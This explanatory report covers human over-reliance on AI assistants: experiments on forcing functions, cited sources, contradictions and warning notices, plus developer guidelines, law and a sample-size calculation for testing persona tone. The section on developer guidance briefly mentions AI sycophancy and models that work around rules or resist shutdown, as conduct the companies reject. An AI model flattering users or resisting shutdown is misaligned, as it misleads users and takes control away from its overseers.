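A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts people as they make a decision so that they think it through. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Before ChatGPT existed, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with a simulated AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. The AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

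The ordinary design showed people the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made them click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary design and 48% with forcing. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary design and 27% with forcing. Even with forcing, they did worse than people who had no AI, who got 49% of the same questions right.

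The benefit was smaller for the whole decision, which also included the replacement. People adopted the AI's full wrong suggestion 30% of the time with the ordinary design and 26% with forcing, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all the questions, they identified the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as with the ordinary design (56%). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67% with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues did not test that difference, but it suggests that some under-reliance offset the gain.

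People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from them. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11% in that group. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The designs may therefore do the least for the people most likely to accept an answer without thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on generative AI. They gave 214 people five writing projects, three of which contained planted errors. In each project, an AI proposed a plan and wrote a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

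The only significant difference in over-reliance was between the questions about assumptions and the what-if exercise, which had the highest over-reliance of all. Neither differed significantly from having no exercise, although the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively according to the paper's abstract. The results for accuracy also conflict. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures, but it had lower odds of an accurate judgment than the group with no exercise in a statistical model that adjusted for people's characteristics and the task. The experiment is a reason to test each prompt before using it, since a badly chosen one may do nothing or make matters worse.

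### Sources and contradictions

Giving people something to check may work better than telling them to think harder. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from a fictional language model. Its answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and included three clickable sources.

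| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the acceptance rates. Without sources, sensitivity is negative because people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

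Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Sources alone were more useful, increasing acceptance of right answers by 6 points and reducing acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. An assistant that links to its evidence may therefore lose much of the benefit if it also adds a persuasive explanation.

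People clicked a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had sources. They spent longer on wrong answers with sources (1.39 minutes compared with 0.89, when there was no explanation), possibly because they were resolving a conflict between the answer and the source. But some said that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If an assistant cites pages that do not support its answer, people who never open them may trust it more for no good reason.

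People may also click less in ordinary use. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbots supplied links with every answer, but those links made up only 1% of the ordinary websites that participants visited. Most participants who checked answers preferred to search for themselves. Designers should measure how many people open the links, and how many catch an error as a result, before treating links as a safeguard.

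Contradictions can also alert people to an error. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the model wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

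Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and each belonged to a particular question, so those questions may have been easier. None of the right answers contained one, so the comparison can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers. They probably do, because when Chen and colleagues put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally, people accepted far fewer of the contradictory ones overall. A developer could have software highlight contradictions for the user, but this would help only to the extent that contradictions indicate errors. Correcting the answer before anyone sees it would be better.

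### Warnings that the AI can make mistakes

The simplest way to prompt users to check an AI's answers is a standing notice. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested one on 186 medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Each student diagnosed three written cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half the students also saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it.

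The title is stronger than the result. The trial found no sign that the warning changed how often students took advice, but the odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so it could have missed a large effect in either direction. The students also followed so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have reduced it further. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake, and the trial therefore did not measure over-reliance.

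Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did give people advice that was clearly good or bad. They recruited 400 people to answer questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of chickpeas. Everyone answered alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. Some saw a reminder to verify the information, some saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink, and some saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. These are the results for the law school questions:

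| | Bad advice followed | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer implied, not stated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced over-reliance, but people also seemed to reject more good advice, though not significantly more. Only the reminder appeared to reduce both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. With the reminder, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). This was one of 36 comparisons, and the reminder did not significantly improve the same ratio in the estimation task, so the benefit may not be reliable.

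The estimation task is the clearest example of reducing over-reliance at the expense of more under-reliance. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, people followed 85% of bad advice in its ordinary form and 57% when they had to work out the final number themselves. But they also rejected 33% of good advice, up from 9%. Their sensitivity was about 0.3 either way, so the extra effort made them use the advice less without helping them tell good advice from bad. If the assistant were usually right, the extra effort would have left them worse off.

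A permanent reminder may also stop working once people are used to seeing it, as Bo, Wan and Anderson acknowledge. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study they describe, criticism of AI as a source made people trust it less in general but did not reduce the influence of its specific false claims. More specific information looks more promising. In another study, descriptions of where a model tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. A designer could apply this by noting, beside an answer about tax thresholds, that the assistant often gets them wrong.

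Training users is another option, but it can't be the only protection. The doctors in the trial summarised by NEJM Clinician had all taken a course on AI, and ChatGPT's errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without the course.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and said it could be adapted. The February 2025 version also tells the assistant not to say yes to everything like a sycophant, and to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the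 assistant.

OpenAI therefore treats warmth and agreement as separate choices, which fits the evidence. In December 2025, it added settings for making ChatGPT more or less warm and enthusiastic, alongside a choice of ready-made personalities. These settings let people who dislike praise turn it down, but they are a weak safeguard against over-reliance because people can judge which tone they enjoy much more easily than which one leads them to accept unnoticed errors.

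In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks for both warmth and honesty. Claude should not tell even the small lies that many people consider polite, and it should convey how certain it is. Anthropic distinguishes reliance that a person would endorse on reflection from reliance that does not serve them. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while encouraging them to have other sources of support.

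Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, gives the most weight to human control. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions concern what a model does more than how it speaks. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

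All three companies describe how they want their models to behave. Users may still accept too many of a model's mistakes even when it follows this guidance, so a company would also have to measure what users do.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot about animals and mirrors would not normally count.

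The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers will need to check which date now applies to them. The experiments on warnings suggest that knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. Testing whether overseers catch the system's errors would give a provider better evidence that oversight is effective.

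China has focused more on emotional dependence. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft required providers to make clear that users were talking to an AI and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also barred providers from designing a service to replace social contact or cause addiction. The final rules may differ from the draft. Break reminders might limit how long people use a chatbot, but they would not help anyone spot a wrong answer.

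Companies may also be liable for what their chatbots tell people. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, and correct information was available elsewhere on the site. A small notice may not change users' behaviour or the company's responsibility for what its chatbot says.

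### A test before release

Before releasing a persona, a company could measure how it affects users' reliance on the AI. The test would vary tone, expressed confidence and whether the answer is right separately, because changing the whole persona at once could not show which part mattered.

The researchers would start with questions that the assistant has answered wrongly, and prepare one right and one wrong answer to each. They would write every answer in three tones (warm, plain and machine-like) and at two levels of confidence (assured and hedged), keeping the facts the same. Separate raters would check that the warm version seemed warmer but no more confident. The researchers would randomly assign each participant one tone and one level of confidence, and show them a mixture of right and wrong answers.

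People would be paid for accuracy and could check anything they liked. They would not give an answer before seeing the assistant's, since most users don't. For each version, the main results would be the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong answers they accepted. A company should decide in advance how many rejected right answers it would tolerate to prevent one accepted error, because that number depends on the subject. It would also need to measure the finished model's error rate separately, since training a persona can change the answers.

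Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers in the plain tone, and the company wants to know if the warm tone raises this to 65%. The usual formula for the number of judgments needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.65. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 1,470 judgments of wrong answers for each tone.

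Those judgments must be independent, which means one per person. If each person judges several wrong answers, the company needs more judgments, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong answers each person sees and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments. With four wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.25, the factor is 1.75. The company would need about 2,570 judgments for each tone, from about 640 people.

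Even that may be too few. People in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues differed greatly in how readily they agreed with the chatbot. Scaling up from the precision of their estimate gives roughly 1,000 people for each tone, or 3,000 for all three. The published experiments are much smaller:

| Experiment | People | Wrong-answer judgments in each group compared |
|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues (warm or neutral) | 199 | About 300 |
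| Kim and colleagues (each row of the table above) | 308 | 308 |
| Buçinca and colleagues (forcing or ordinary) | 199 | About 330 on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues (four groups) | 214 | About 160 |
| Bo, Wan and Anderson (each version and task) | About 400 | About 100 |

With 300 independent judgments in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to about 71%, but would usually miss a rise to 65%. When such an experiment finds no significant effect, a company can't conclude that its persona is safe. It should check whether the confidence interval rules out the largest rise it is willing to accept.

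Testing whether warmth matters more when the assistant also sounds confident would take about four times as many judgments for an effect of the same size, because it means comparing two differences. The company would also need more people if errors were rarer, as they are in a good assistant. If each person saw 20 answers and only one was wrong, it would need about 1,470 people for each tone.

Companies already test new versions of their products on randomly chosen users, so they could reach these numbers by varying the assistant's tone in ordinary use. They would have to identify its real mistakes afterwards, because deliberately giving false answers to people who had not agreed to an experiment would be hard to justify.
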